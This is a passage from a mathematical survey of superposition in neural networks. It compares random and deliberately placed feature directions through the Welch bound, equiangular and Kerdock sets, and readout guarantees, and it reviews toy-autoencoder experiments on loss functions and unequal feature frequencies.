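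Ten copies of the same basis also reach the Welch bound. Each feature has the same direction as nine others, so no readout can distinguish the ten. On an average input, more than 200 inactive features pass a cut-off of 1, compared with about one for random directions. The noise variance is as low as it can be, but it all comes from each feature's nine overlaps of 1. This problem is visible in the largest overlap but not in the average squared overlap.

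### The largest overlap between random directions

The overlap between two random directions is approximately normal, with standard deviation 1/√m. The largest of N independent normal values is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations from zero. A feature has n − 1 possible partners, so its largest overlap is about √((2 ln n)/m). The whole layer has about n²/2 pairs, which doubles the logarithm, so the largest overlap in the layer is about 2√((ln n)/m).

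In *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, Cai and Jiang (2011) prove the formula for the whole layer when ln n is much smaller than m. They also derive the distribution of the largest overlap, which puts its typical value slightly below the formula's, at about 0.18 instead of 0.19 in the running example. A typical feature's largest overlap with any other feature is about 0.13.

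### Equiangular sets

The largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the average, so the Welch bound also limits the largest overlap μ:

μ ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))).

At high loads the right-hand side is close to 1/√m. In the running example it is 0.030, a sixth of the value for random directions. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves that only equiangular tight frames reach this limit. These are tight frames whose overlaps all have the same size, although the signs may differ. The three directions at 120 degrees are an example, since their overlaps are all −½, which equals the limit of ½ in size.

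An equiangular set in m dimensions has at most m(m + 1)/2 directions, a limit called the Gerzon bound. Each direction w defines a symmetric m-by-m matrix, wwᵀ, and the inner product of two such matrices is the squared overlap of their directions. If all overlaps have the same size below 1, these matrices are linearly independent. The bound follows because the space of symmetric m-by-m matrices has m(m + 1)/2 dimensions.

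Sets of this size are known only in 2, 3, 7 and 23 dimensions, according to *Maximal Sets of Equiangular Lines* (2020). In three dimensions, the six diagonals of an icosahedron form such a set. The sets in 7 and 23 dimensions have 28 and 276 directions, with overlaps of 1/3 and 1/5. Above three dimensions, the Gerzon bound can be reached only if m + 2 is the square of an odd number. Mathematicians long conjectured that this condition was also sufficient, but Makhnev showed that 47 dimensions do not allow a full set, as *Equiangular lines in Euclidean spaces* (2014) recounts.

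In other dimensions the largest sets can be much smaller. *Real equiangular lines in dimensions 18-20 and sharp fixed-angle bounds* (2026) shows that the largest sets in 18, 19 and 20 dimensions have 57, 72 and 90 directions, where the Gerzon bound allows 171, 190 and 210. Requiring a small common overlap reduces the number further. In 49 to 51 dimensions, a set with a common overlap of 1/19 has at most seven more directions than dimensions.

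### Kerdock sets

Far more directions fit if overlaps may be either 0 or 1/√m in size. Two orthonormal bases are mutually unbiased if every direction in one has an overlap of size 1/√m with every direction in the other. Four dimensions have room for three such bases:

- (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1);
- ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1);
- ½(−1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, 1), ½(1, 1, 1, −1).

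These are 12 directions in four dimensions, and no overlap is larger than ½.

In m dimensions there are at most m/2 + 1 mutually unbiased bases, which together contain m²/2 + m directions. *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (2008) notes that constructions reaching this maximum are known only for certain powers of 2. *Complex Lines with Restricted Angles* (2013) explains how to build maximum-size sets of these bases from Kerdock codes when m is a power of 4.

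A Kerdock code is a set of m² strings of m binary digits. Any two strings differ in all m positions, in exactly half of them, or in (m ± √m)/2 of them. Replacing each 0 by 1/√m and each 1 by −1/√m turns the strings into unit vectors. Two vectors whose strings differ in half of the positions are perpendicular, and two whose strings differ in (m ± √m)/2 positions have an overlap of size 1/√m. Strings that differ in every position give opposite vectors, and keeping one vector from each such pair leaves m²/2 directions. Adding the m coordinate axes gives the full set of m²/2 + m directions.

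The method does not work for every width m. *Complex Lines with Restricted Angles* proves that if m is four times a number that is not a perfect square, there are at most two mutually unbiased bases. This rules out 1,000 dimensions, because 1,000 is 4 × 250 and 250 is not a square. The method does work for 1,024 dimensions, because 1,024 is a power of 4.

In 1,024 dimensions, the full Kerdock set has 513 bases, or 525,312 directions, with no overlap above 1/32 (about 0.031). Ten of these bases provide 10,240 directions, so the numbers of features and dimensions are almost the same as in the running example. These directions form a tight frame, so they also have the lowest possible average noise. For 10,240 random directions, the largest overlap would be about 0.18, almost six times as large.

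### Is random placement already near-optimal?

A 2026 post, *how much superposition is there*, argues that careful placement gains almost nothing. It accompanies the benchmark *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The post measures superposition by finding each feature's largest absolute overlap and averaging these values over all features.

By this measure, the benchmark has more superposition than 10 trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions. The post treats 10 trillion as a rough upper limit on the number of concepts in a language model, about one for every token in a typical training run. It gives a value of 0.14 for the benchmark, while the paper gives 0.15. The formula for random directions gives 0.15 for the benchmark and about 0.08 for the 10 trillion directions. (The paper's simplified formula, √(ln n/m), gives only 0.11 for the benchmark because it lacks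 a factor of 2 under the root.)

The comparison also holds for average noise if both layers have the same number of active features, because the noise then depends only on the width.

The post's claim about optimal placement is correct for average noise. By the Welch bound, no arrangement of the benchmark's features can reduce the noise variance by more than about 5% compared with random directions. For 10 trillion features in 8,192 dimensions, the largest possible reduction is less than one part in a billion.

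But the claim is about the largest overlap, and it fails at the benchmark's own size. The Kerdock set in 256 dimensions has 33,024 directions, twice as many as the benchmark in a third of the dimensions, with no overlap above 1/16, or 0.0625. This is less than half of the benchmark's average worst overlap. To use all 768 dimensions, one can divide them into three perpendicular blocks of 256 and place 21 or 22 of the Kerdock bases in each. The resulting 16,384 directions still have no overlap above 0.0625, and their average noise is almost exactly at the Welch bound.

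The table gives the largest overlaps for several sizes. The lower bounds apply to every possible arrangement.

| Features | Dimensions | Random, typical worst partner | Random, largest of all pairs | Lower bound | Kerdock bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 1,024 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 525,312 | 1,024 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 16,384 | 768 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.035 | 0.063 |
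| 10 trillion | 8,192 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.015 | none |

The post bases its claim on a formula for how many non-overlapping caps fit on a sphere. It treats the result as the smallest value the largest overlap can take, and notes that the leading term, √(2 ln n/m), is the same as for random directions. However, this value is not a lower limit for deliberately placed directions. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derives it for a different situation. If one random direction is added to n others, then with high probability it overlaps none of them by more than √(1 − n^(−2/(m−1))), wherever they are. This bound is close to √(2 ln n/m) when ln n is much smaller than m.

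A related argument shows that a set at least this good always exists. Suppose we place directions one at a time and never allow an overlap above μ. Each existing direction excludes at most about a fraction exp(−mμ²/2) of the sphere, and another direction fits as long as the excluded regions do not cover the whole sphere. We can therefore always place n directions with no overlap above about √(2 ln n/m), but a more carefully chosen arrangement may have much smaller overlaps.

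How much better depends on how n grows with m. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a theorem by Alon about matrices with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere. It implies that keeping every overlap below μ requires a width of at least order

ln n/(μ² ln(1/μ)).

Random directions need a width of order ln n/μ², and the best arrangement can reduce this by at most a factor of order ln(1/μ).

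If the largest allowed overlap μ is fixed while the width m grows, the number of directions n can grow exponentially with m. Random placement then needs a width within a constant factor of the smallest possible. If n grows only as a power of m, the largest overlap can shrink in proportion to 1/√m. Then ln(1/μ) is of the same order as ln n, and a good arrangement, such as a Kerdock set, can remove the logarithmic factor from the required width. Placing 525,312 random directions with no overlap above 1/32 would take about 49,000 dimensions, while the Kerdock set needs 1,024.

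Ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions are also in the range where n is a modest power of m, since 8,192 to the power 3.3 is about 10 trillion. The ordinary Welch bound is weak here, but Datta and colleagues derive stronger versions for very large sets. They raise every entry of the Gram matrix to a power t, which leaves the ones on the diagonal unchanged and gives a matrix of rank at most C(m + t − 1, t), the number of ways to choose t items from m + t − 1. Repeating the Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives

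μ^(2t) ≥ [n/C(m + t − 1, t) − 1]/(n − 1).

With t = 3, the lower bound for this case is about 0.015. Placing directions one at a time guarantees a largest overlap of about 0.08, so the optimum lies between the two. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) links the general problem of finding the best arrangement to open questions about spherical codes and sphere packing.

### Guarantees for every input

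The largest overlap, μ, matters when a readout must be accurate on every input. If at most k features are active and no value exceeds 1 in size, the crosstalk on any feature is at most kμ, so the error stays below ε if μ is less than ε/k.

With 10,240 features in 1,024 dimensions and an allowed error of 0.5, this rule covers two active features for random directions and 15 for Kerdock bases. Covering 50 would require overlaps below 0.01. By the Welch bound, 10,000 features need about 5,000 dimensions to keep overlaps that small, even in a perfect arrangement. Random directions would need more than 300,000 dimensions, although 10,000 would be enough to give each feature its own.

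Since μ cannot be much smaller than 1/√m at high loads, the rule requires a width of order k²/ε². As Shi and colleagues point out, this requirement applies only to this rule, and a different linear readout might succeed at a smaller width.

Garg and colleagues prove that no linear readout can do much better. They allow any feature directions and a separate readout vector for each feature, and require an error below ε on every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, a width of order k² ln n is enough, and random directions with a tied readout achieve it. Every arrangement needs a width of at least order

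(k²/ln k) ln(n/k).

Their proof constructs an input on which a narrower layer fails:

1. Consider the matrix of inner products between readout vectors and feature directions. Its rank is at most m, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each feature has to be readable when it is active alone.
2. If m is too small, Alon's theorem shows that the matrix must have an entry larger than ε/k off the diagonal. One such entry is not enough to break the guarantee, so Garg and colleagues apply the theorem separately to every group of n/(4k + 1) features. Every group contains a pair with an entry this large.
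3. Turán's theorem, a result about how many connections a network must have if every large group contains one, then implies that such pairs are common. Some feature must receive crosstalk above ε/k from at least 2k others.
4. At least k of these contributions have the same sign. If exactly those k features are active with a value of 1, their crosstalk adds up to more than ε.

The lower bound applies only when ε is greater than k^(3/2)√5/√n. In the running example that expression is about 8, so the bound does not apply. Garg and colleagues consider the restriction minor because they are mainly interested in much sparser inputs, with k no larger than about ln n.

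A threshold does not avoid the quadratic growth either. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for identifying exactly which features are active when features are 0 or 1 and k is less than √n. The bound holds even with a bias and any increasing activation function. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that k is limited to about √m for random directions and a tied readout. Because of the lower bound, better directions or untied readout vectors can raise this limit by at most a logarithmic factor.

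The nonlinear decoders used in compressed sensing can recover every k-sparse input with a width of order k ln(n/k), so the quadratic limit does not apply to them.

With untied readouts, large overlaps between feature directions can be harmless. Garg and colleagues start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, cₙ, a* and b*. Feature i has direction cᵢ + λa* and readout vector cᵢ + λb*. If λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, because they share the large component along a*. But a* is nearly perpendicular to every readout vector, so this component adds little crosstalk, and a width of order k² ln n is still enough for every input. This only works with long vectors. If all directions and readout vectors have length 1, a small error requires each readout vector to nearly coincide with its feature's direction and different feature directions to be nearly perpendicular.

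### Typical inputs

On a typical input, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so crosstalk grows as √k instead of k. Vompa's guarantee for random directions and any one set of active features therefore needs a width proportional to k, not k².

Vompa also compared simulated failure rates with an estimate that treats the crosstalk as normally distributed. The simulations used 512 to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions, with 2 to 24 features active and 40,000 trials per setting. The estimate became more accurate as failures became rarer.

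For independent features with a tied linear readout, the directions affect the noise variance only through the sum of squared overlaps. In the running example, a typical feature's largest overlap is about 0.13, and its square contributes less than 0.2% of this sum. Reducing that overlap to 0.03 would therefore barely change the noise on a typical input.

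## How much better than random are trained toy models?

Gradient descent can move a toy autoencoder's feature directions anywhere, so trained models show how much of the possible improvement over random placement training achieves. When features are independent and equally frequent, large trained models reach the lowest possible noise variance. At high load, this minimum is close to the variance under random placement, so the gain is small.

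### The first large-scale test

Cowsik and colleagues trained toy autoencoders with 128 to 8,192 features, over a grid of firing probabilities p and ratios m/n. Active features took values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each training step used 1,024 inputs, and training stopped when the average loss over 100 steps was no lower than over the previous 100.

Cowsik and colleagues studied the product of the model's separate encoder and decoder matrices. Entry (i, j) of this n-by-n matrix is the effect of feature j on the readout of feature i. The diagonal entries are the signal and the rest are crosstalk. With a tied readout, the product would be the Gram matrix.

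In a model with 512 features and p = 4.5%, the diagonal entries were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases were −0.18 ± 0.01. The other entries averaged about zero and looked like noise. Without crosstalk, a feature of value x therefore produces the output ReLU(1.29x − 0.18). The output is zero for x below 0.14, correct at x = 0.62, and 0.11 too high at x = 1.

The bias and diagonal fit the small-noise theory of the threshold readout, in which the diagonal exceeds 1 by the size of the bias times E[v]/E[v²]. This ratio is 1.5 for values uniform on [0, 1], so a bias of −0.18 implies a diagonal of 1.27, close to the measured 1.29.

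With 128 features, the diagonal entries varied noticeably between features of the same model when p and m/n were both small. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that such models have too few crosstalk terms for the fluctuations to average out. As n grew, the diagonal entries, biases and noise variances all became more uniform across features. The Lyapunov ratio, which measures how much a few overlaps dominate the crosstalk, also fell towards zero, even for the worst feature in each model.

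In a large model, the loss therefore depends on only three numbers: the common diagonal entry, the common bias and the common noise variance.

### A hand-built model with the same loss

Training can choose the diagonal entry and the bias freely, but the noise variance has a lower limit. If each readout is rescaled to give its feature's full value, Cowsik and colleagues show that the average noise variance is at least

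Var(x)(n/m − 1).

This extends the Welch bound to untied readouts, where the encoder and decoder are separate matrices. The bound is reached only when the table is symmetric and its nonzero eigenvalues are all equal. A tied readout of a tight frame already meets these conditions, so untying the matrices cannot lower the minimum.

To test whether trained models reach this limit, Cowsik and colleagues built weights that reach it exactly. They started from a Hadamard matrix, an n-by-n matrix of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular, with n a power of 2. They kept m of the rows. The columns of what is left, divided by √m, are the n feature directions. For example, a 4-by-4 Hadamard matrix without its row of 1s gives four directions in three dimensions:

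(1, 1, 1)/√3, (−1, 1, −1)/√3, (1, −1, −1)/√3, (−1, −1, 1)/√3.

These point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and every overlap is −1/3.

In the standard Hadamard matrix, each row of the Gram matrix contains the same overlaps in a different order, so every feature has the same noise variance. A plot of the Gram matrix has a fractal pattern.

Cowsik and colleagues then chose the best diagonal entry and bias numerically. The resulting loss was essentially the same as that of trained models over a range of ratios m/n. Although the trained weights look irregular and the hand-built ones are highly regular, this has little effect on the loss because their overall statistics agree.

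The comparison included the best linear model but not random directions, so it does not show how much training improves on random placement.

A different activation function would not help much either. Cowsik and colleagues prove that if the noise is Gaussian, any function applied to each readout separately leaves a loss of at least order p²n/m. The ReLU achieves this up to a logarithmic factor. Even a decoder given the set of active features would still have to estimate their values from noisy readouts. In the running example, noise and lost signal on active features make up almost 90% of the loss in the small-noise formula.

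### Overlaps and loss in trained models

Guo and colleagues tested the noise theory more directly by comparing three versions of the toy autoencoder. The first was unrestricted. The second learned its directions freely, but they all had to have the same length. The third kept its random starting directions and adjusted only their common length and a common bias.

With 10,000 features and 50 active on average, the first two versions had almost the same loss, lengths and biases at widths of 350 and above. The third version's loss curve had a similar shape.

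In the equal-length version, Guo and colleagues found that the mean and variance of the overlaps both reached the theoretical minimum at every setting they tested, so the trained directions formed nearly tight frames. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, that minimum variance is 0.0009, compared with 0.001 for random directions.

The random-projection approximation already uses this minimum variance, but the trained loss was still slightly lower than predicted because the trained noise had a light positive tail.

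To see whether this gap closes in larger systems, Guo and colleagues increased n while keeping k/n and m/n fixed. They could not train models large enough for the loss to stop changing, so they fitted the curve A + Bn^α to the measured losses and used A as the limit. Where the curve fitted poorly, they used the lowest measured loss, which is only an upper bound on the limit.

They then repeated this for smaller values of k/n, and the estimated limits approached the theoretical loss as features became rarer. This evidence relies partly on extrapolation, but it agrees with their finding that the asymmetry of the noise disappears as m/n goes to zero.

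### Three sources of improvement

Compared with random directions, a trained arrangement can have a flatter spectrum, more equal noise across features, and overlaps whose signs suit the ReLU.

The flatter spectrum lowers the noise variance by a fraction of about m/n. When the noise is small, the loss of a threshold readout falls by roughly the same fraction. Ivanov and colleagues offer a reason why training finds such arrangements. In their analysis, tight frames that use the layer's full capacity are stable under gradient descent.

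Equalising the noise across features barely lowers the loss in a large model, because random directions already give every feature nearly the same noise variance. The loss is also nearly linear in this variance, so the extra loss on noisier features almost cancels the lower loss on the others. In the running example, the small-noise formula gives a reduction of about 0.02%.

Borobia and colleagues measured a related effect for the best untied readout, rescaled to full signal. With this readout, crosstalk exceeds its minimum only if some features are harder than others to separate from the rest. At a load of 2, crosstalk between random directions exceeded the minimum by 1.9% in 50 dimensions and by 0.25% in 400.

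The signs of the overlaps matter because the ReLU removes negative crosstalk on inactive features. At a load of 2, the features can form opposite pairs along perpendicular axes, so that each has an overlap of −1 with its partner and 0 with every other feature. The total squared overlap is the same as in any other tight frame of this size, but the readouts are wrong only when both members of a pair are active.

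Opposite pairs also help at higher loads. For example, five orthonormal bases, each rotated at random and with both signs of every direction included, form a tight frame with a load of 10. Each feature's squared overlaps with the others add up to 9, as the Welch bound requires. One of the nine units comes from the opposite feature and does no harm unless both are active, while the other eight behave like ordinary noise.

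The table applies the small-noise formula to these arrangements, with 10,000 features and k = 50. Losses are in thousandths per feature.

| Arrangement | Load 2 (m = 5,000) | Load 10 (m = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Tight frame with Gaussian noise | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Tight frame of opposite pairs | 0.02 | 0.75 |

At a load of 10, pairing reduces the loss further, by almost as much as the flatter spectrum does. At a load of 2, it reduces the loss of a Gaussian tight frame more than fivefold. Cowsik and colleagues conclude that trained models learn the optimal symmetric algorithm, but this calculation suggests that the algorithm is optimal only among arrangements with Gaussian noise.

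Large trained models do not seem to arrange all their features in opposite pairs. At a load of 2, opposite pairs have a Lyapunov ratio of 1 for any number of features, whereas the ratios that Cowsik and colleagues measured fell towards zero. One possible reason is that no feature has a nearly opposite partner in a high-dimensional random start, so training does little to push any two particular features into a pair. Guo and colleagues found a light positive tail, which shows that training makes some use of signs, though the effect on the loss was slight.

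### Why small models gain more

The gain can be larger, as with five features in two dimensions. In a regular pentagon, each feature has an overlap of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two. Its squared overlaps add up to 1.5, compared with an average of 2 for random directions.

The difference is much greater if we count only positive overlaps, which cause the false outputs when a single feature is active. Their squares add up to 0.19 in the pentagon, compared with an average sum of 1 for random directions. That is about a fivefold reduction, whereas the sum over all overlaps is only a quarter lower.

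In the running example, the squared positive overlaps add up to about 5 for random directions. A tight frame with equally many positive and negative overlaps lowers this sum to 4.5, and arranging the directions in opposite pairs lowers it to 4.

At high loads, geometry limits how far a model can avoid positive overlaps. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can have no positive overlaps, and opposite pairs reach this limit, so some overlaps must be positive when the load exceeds 2. The average overlap also cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), which is −0.0001 in the running example. A typical overlap there is about 0.03 in size, so positive and negative overlaps must nearly balance.

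Small random arrangements are also more likely to be unusually bad. Among five random directions in a plane, the closest two are on average only about 14 degrees apart, an overlap of 0.97, so a readout can hardly distinguish those two features. After training, the closest two are 72 degrees apart. In a large layer, each feature's noise combines thousands of overlaps, so one unusually close pair has little effect on the average.

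### Does squared error favour superposition?

All of these models learned to store more features than they had dimensions by minimising squared error. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Linda and Phil argue that squared error gives a network no incentive to do this and is an unusually bad loss for any toy model of superposition.

Their main calculation uses n features, exactly one of which is active, with a value of 1. The network stores them in m dimensions and reads them with a linear decoder that has no bias. If it gives m features a dimension each and drops the rest, the squared error is 1 on inputs where a dropped feature is active and 0 otherwise, so the average is 1 − m/n.

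Suppose instead that groups of n/m features share a direction. An active feature then produces the same output c for every member of its group, and the squared error is

(1 − c)² + (n/m − 1)c².

The best c is m/n, which again gives a loss of 1 − m/n. Linda and Phil also find a loss of 1 − m/n for three features in a triangle and four in a tetrahedron. Random directions do slightly worse if every readout uses the same scaling constant.

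They suspect but do not prove that, with the best possible readout, every arrangement spanning all m dimensions has the same loss in this setting. The earlier result on linear readouts proves it. With exactly one active feature, chosen uniformly, every pattern of feature values of a given size contributes equally to the average squared error. The best untied readout loses n − m of the n perpendicular patterns for any such arrangement.

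The average squared error depends on overlaps only through their squares, so many tiny overlaps can add as much error as one overlap of 1, even though an overlap of 1 makes two features impossible to tell apart.

Linda and Phil also trained linear autoencoders with three to five features in two dimensions, five times for each setting and loss function. With one active feature, squared error produced no consistent arrangement, and some directions nearly coincided. The fourth power of the error and two versions of cross-entropy, a loss used for classification, produced clearer patterns. With four or five features, however, binary cross-entropy stored two features and dropped the others, so the result was not superposition.

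Guo and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for the toy autoencoder. They find that when features are sparse, adding one feature opposite to a stored one always lowers the loss. For values uniform on [0, 2], their formulas imply that this lowers the loss whenever features are active on fewer than four-sevenths of inputs. Their Gaussian approximation gives the same result for several added features, and the benefit exceeds the harm by a factor of order n/k.

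The two results differ because of the ReLU after the readout. If a new feature B points in the opposite direction to a stored feature A, B's readout is negative when only A is active. The ReLU sets this value to zero, so an error occurs only if both features are active. A linear readout keeps the negative value. Its loss is lowest when both outputs are halved, and that loss is the same as if B had been dropped.

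The table separates the effect of the readout from that of the loss function. Every entry is for three binary features in two dimensions, with exactly one feature active in each input and no bias. Each entry is the lowest total error, averaged over the three inputs.

| Arrangement | Squared error, linear readout | Squared error, ReLU after readout | Fourth power, linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
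| Drop one feature | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two features share a direction | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Triangle | 1/3 | 0 | 1/27 |

Adding a ReLU after the readout is enough to make squared error favour the triangle. With a linear readout, a higher power of the error also favours the triangle, because it penalises one large error more than several small ones. The inputs are the same in every column, so sparsity and binary values do not explain the disagreement.

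The claim about squared error therefore holds for linear readouts but not for all toy models. Linda and Phil themselves note that the effective loss in the original toy autoencoder was not plain squared error.

### Networks with a linear output layer

A ReLU elsewhere in the network does not necessarily solve the problem. Braun and colleagues presented a small network that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced this apparent success to an unintended term in the training targets that mixed the inputs together. The network's advantage grew with the size of this term and vanished without it.

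In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and retrained the network. Each of the 100 inputs was active with probability 0.02 and had a value between −1 and 1. The network had 50 ReLU neurons followed by a linear output layer, so nothing filtered the crosstalk in the outputs.

When trained on squared error, the network learned half of the 100 functions perfectly and did not learn the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Training on powers of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly.

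Borobia and colleagues found a similar contrast in networks of 50 to 400 neurons with a ReLU before a linear output layer. Training with squared error gave some features much shorter directions than others, and crosstalk relative to the signal was typically about 19 to 32 times its minimum, even with the best untied readout for each network. When the networks were trained with the fourth power of the error instead, it was within 0.1% of the minimum.

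Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also compared trained and random arrangements, using one of these fourth-power networks. In their trained network, each feature strongly activates five to seven neurons, and each neuron responds strongly to 10 to 12 features. They replaced this pattern with random ones in which each feature used five neurons. For every pattern, they fitted one strength for the chosen neurons, one for the others and a scale for the decoder.

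| Pattern of neurons | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 |
| Random, every neuron used equally often | 1.67 |
| Random, adjusted to reduce overlaps | 1.36 |
| Every neuron used equally often, adjusted to reduce overlaps | 1.12 |
| Learned pattern, with the same three fitted numbers | 1.13 |

Most of the trained network's advantage comes from using neurons evenly and having smaller overlaps. The exact pattern matters little, since a designed pattern works as well as the learned one under the same restrictions. Most of the remaining difference comes from adjusting individual weights. These ratios use the fourth power of the error, which emphasizes large errors much more than squared error does, so they cannot be compared directly with the gains in the toy autoencoder.

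Borobia and colleagues measured how the advantage of trained networks over random directions changes with width. Their worst-case test calculates how many binary features can be active, in any combination, before some feature becomes impossible to detect with a linear readout and a threshold. At a load of 2 and a width of 50, trained networks scored 4.5 on this limit and random directions scored 3.2. At a width of 400, the scores were 10.5 and 8.9, so the relative advantage fell from 42% to 18%.

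This decline may partly reflect insufficient training, because Borobia and colleagues trained networks of every width for the same 50,000 steps. They say they cannot separate this effect from a real limit on how much training can help.

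## What changes when features differ in frequency or occur together?

The formula k E[v²]/m for the noise variance assumes that all features are equally frequent and fire independently. In real data, a few words and concepts are common while most are rare, and related ones tend to appear in the same texts. Unequal frequency changes the theory only moderately, because the crosstalk is still a sum of independent terms. Co-occurrence can change it much more, since the variance may grow as k² instead of k, or the crosstalk may help reconstruct the feature being read out.

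### Loss and width under unequal frequencies

Suppose feature j fires with probability pⱼ, independently of the others. If feature directions are random, its squared overlap with any other feature averages 1/m however often it fires, so the noise variance is still k E[v²]/m, with k = Σⱼpⱼ. But a network that learns its directions may give frequent features less overlap than rare ones.

Liu and colleagues studied features of differing frequency in toy autoencoders with n = 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. Active features took values drawn uniformly from [0, 2], and one feature was active on average. A feature's probability of being active fell with its frequency rank i, in proportion to exp(−i/400) (exponential), i^(−1.2) (power law) or n − i (linear). Under the power law, the ten most frequent features account for about half of all activity.

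To control how many features a model stored, they changed the weight decay, a training rule that normally shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With ordinary weight decay, the models stored roughly m features and gave the rest directions of almost zero length. When they replaced the shrinkage with a pull towards length 1, every feature kept a direction. They call the first outcome weak superposition and the second strong superposition.

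Under weak superposition, nearly all the loss comes from discarded features. If a model stores the r most frequent features perfectly, its total loss is

E[v²] Σᵢ>ᵣ pᵢ.

How fast the loss falls with width depends on how much activity the rarer features account for. For frequencies proportional to i^(−α) with α above 1, and n much larger than m, the loss falls as m^(−(α−1)). At α = 1.2, doubling the width would lower the loss by only 13%. For the exponential and linear distributions, the loss did not follow a power law.

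Under strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for all three distributions, with fitted exponents of 1.01 ± 0.05 for the exponential, 1.0 ± 0.1 for the power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 for the linear one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the overlaps. The loss is roughly a weighted sum of squared overlaps, and the frequencies determine only the weights. If the overlaps that matter all shrink as 1/√m, the loss falls as 1/m whatever the weights are.

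In smaller models with 1,000 features, the loss was roughly proportional to k as k varied from 1 to about 7.5. The noise theory predicts growth as k² when all features are stored, but it assumes that many features are active at once, so this measurement does not necessarily contradict it.

### The exponent for steep power laws

The 1/m law fails when frequencies fall very steeply. Liu and colleagues trained models with 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, varying α from 0 to 2. Under strong superposition, the exponent of the loss roughly followed the rule

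max{1, 2(α − 1)}.

It stayed near 1 up to α = 1.5 and then rose, reaching about 2 at α = 2.

Their explanation divides the features into two groups. Because of the Gerzon bound on equiangular sets, they suppose that about m²/2 of the most frequent features can keep their overlaps near 1/√m. These contribute a loss proportional to 1/m. The remaining features are squeezed together, with large overlaps that need not shrink as the layer widens. In the worst case, their contribution is proportional to their total frequency, and

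Σ i^(−α) over i > m²/2 is proportional to m^(−2(α−1)).

This explains both exponents but not why the larger one applies. When two power laws are added, the one that falls more slowly dominates at large widths, so the sum should follow the smaller exponent. Liu and colleagues suggest that training determines which group dominates and favours the faster decay, but they describe the larger-exponent rule as an observation and cannot predict where the change occurs.

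The range of widths is also a problem for this explanation. With 1,000 features, m²/2 exceeds n once m reaches 45, and no feature then has to be squeezed. Retraining the models with 50 to 150 dimensions still gave an exponent of about 1 for α below 1.5. For larger α, the exponent rose, but by less than the rule predicts. The result for moderate α is therefore better supported than the formula for steep power laws. Language models fall in the moderate range if tokens are treated as features, since token frequencies have α near 1.

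### How frequent features are arranged

In the strongly superposed models, the lengths of the feature directions fell into two groups, one just above 1 and one just below. The most frequent features were in the longer group, which contained far more than m features, up to roughly m²/2. The mean squared overlap between its directions was close to the Welch bound.

That alone is weak evidence of careful placement, because for 800 directions in 40 dimensions the Welch bound is only 5% below the average for random directions. The variance of the overlaps' absolute values is more informative, since it is 0 in an equiangular set and (1 − 2/π)/m, or about 0.36/m, for random directions in m dimensions.

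Liu and colleagues found that most trained models had a much smaller variance than random directions, especially when the features had similar frequencies. Frequent features were therefore closer to equiangular than at the start of training. When feature frequencies followed a steep power law, the variance could exceed the random value. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the most frequent features take up more of the available angles.

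Features in the shorter group had a mean squared overlap above 1/m. In some models this overlap was close to 1 and barely fell as the width grew, so some rare features were almost indistinguishable. Liu and colleagues think their division into two groups oversimplifies, and they suspect that the space given to a feature decreases continuously with its frequency.

### Leverage scores

Guo and colleagues measure this space with the leverage score, which is a feature's share of the m dimensions. For unit directions with frame operator F = Σⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ, the score is

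hᵢ = wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ.

The score hᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and the scores of all features add to m if the directions span the space. A feature perpendicular to all others has a score of 1. For a feature that lies in a single eigenspace of F, such as a member of an opposite pair or a triangle, the score equals the feature's dimensionality. For independent features of equal variance, hᵢ is also the fraction of feature i's variance that the best untied linear readout recovers.

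If feature i lies in a single eigenspace of F, its squared overlaps with the other features add up to exactly 1/hᵢ − 1. Otherwise the sum is larger. Guo and colleagues assume that the difference is small and that each feature overlaps with frequent and rare features alike. The noise variance on feature i is then

σᵢ² ≈ (k/n) E[v²] (1/hᵢ − 1),

which is nearly proportional to 1/hᵢ when the load is high. With equal shares, hᵢ = m/n, this gives the noise variance of a tight frame.

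The random-projection approximation treats all stored features alike. When all features are stored, its predicted loss depends almost entirely on the average firing probability, so unequal frequencies should make no difference. But in experiments with 10,000 features, 10 active on average, and frequencies following mild power laws, the loss fell as the frequencies became more unequal.

To see how larger shares could lower the loss, suppose that half of the features in the running example fire with probability 0.008 and the other half with probability 0.002. The average is still 0.005, so k is still 50. By the small-noise formula for a threshold readout, the loss on feature i is σᵢ²A(pᵢ), where

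A(p) = min over β of {g(β) + p[β²σ_v²/E[v²] + 1]}.

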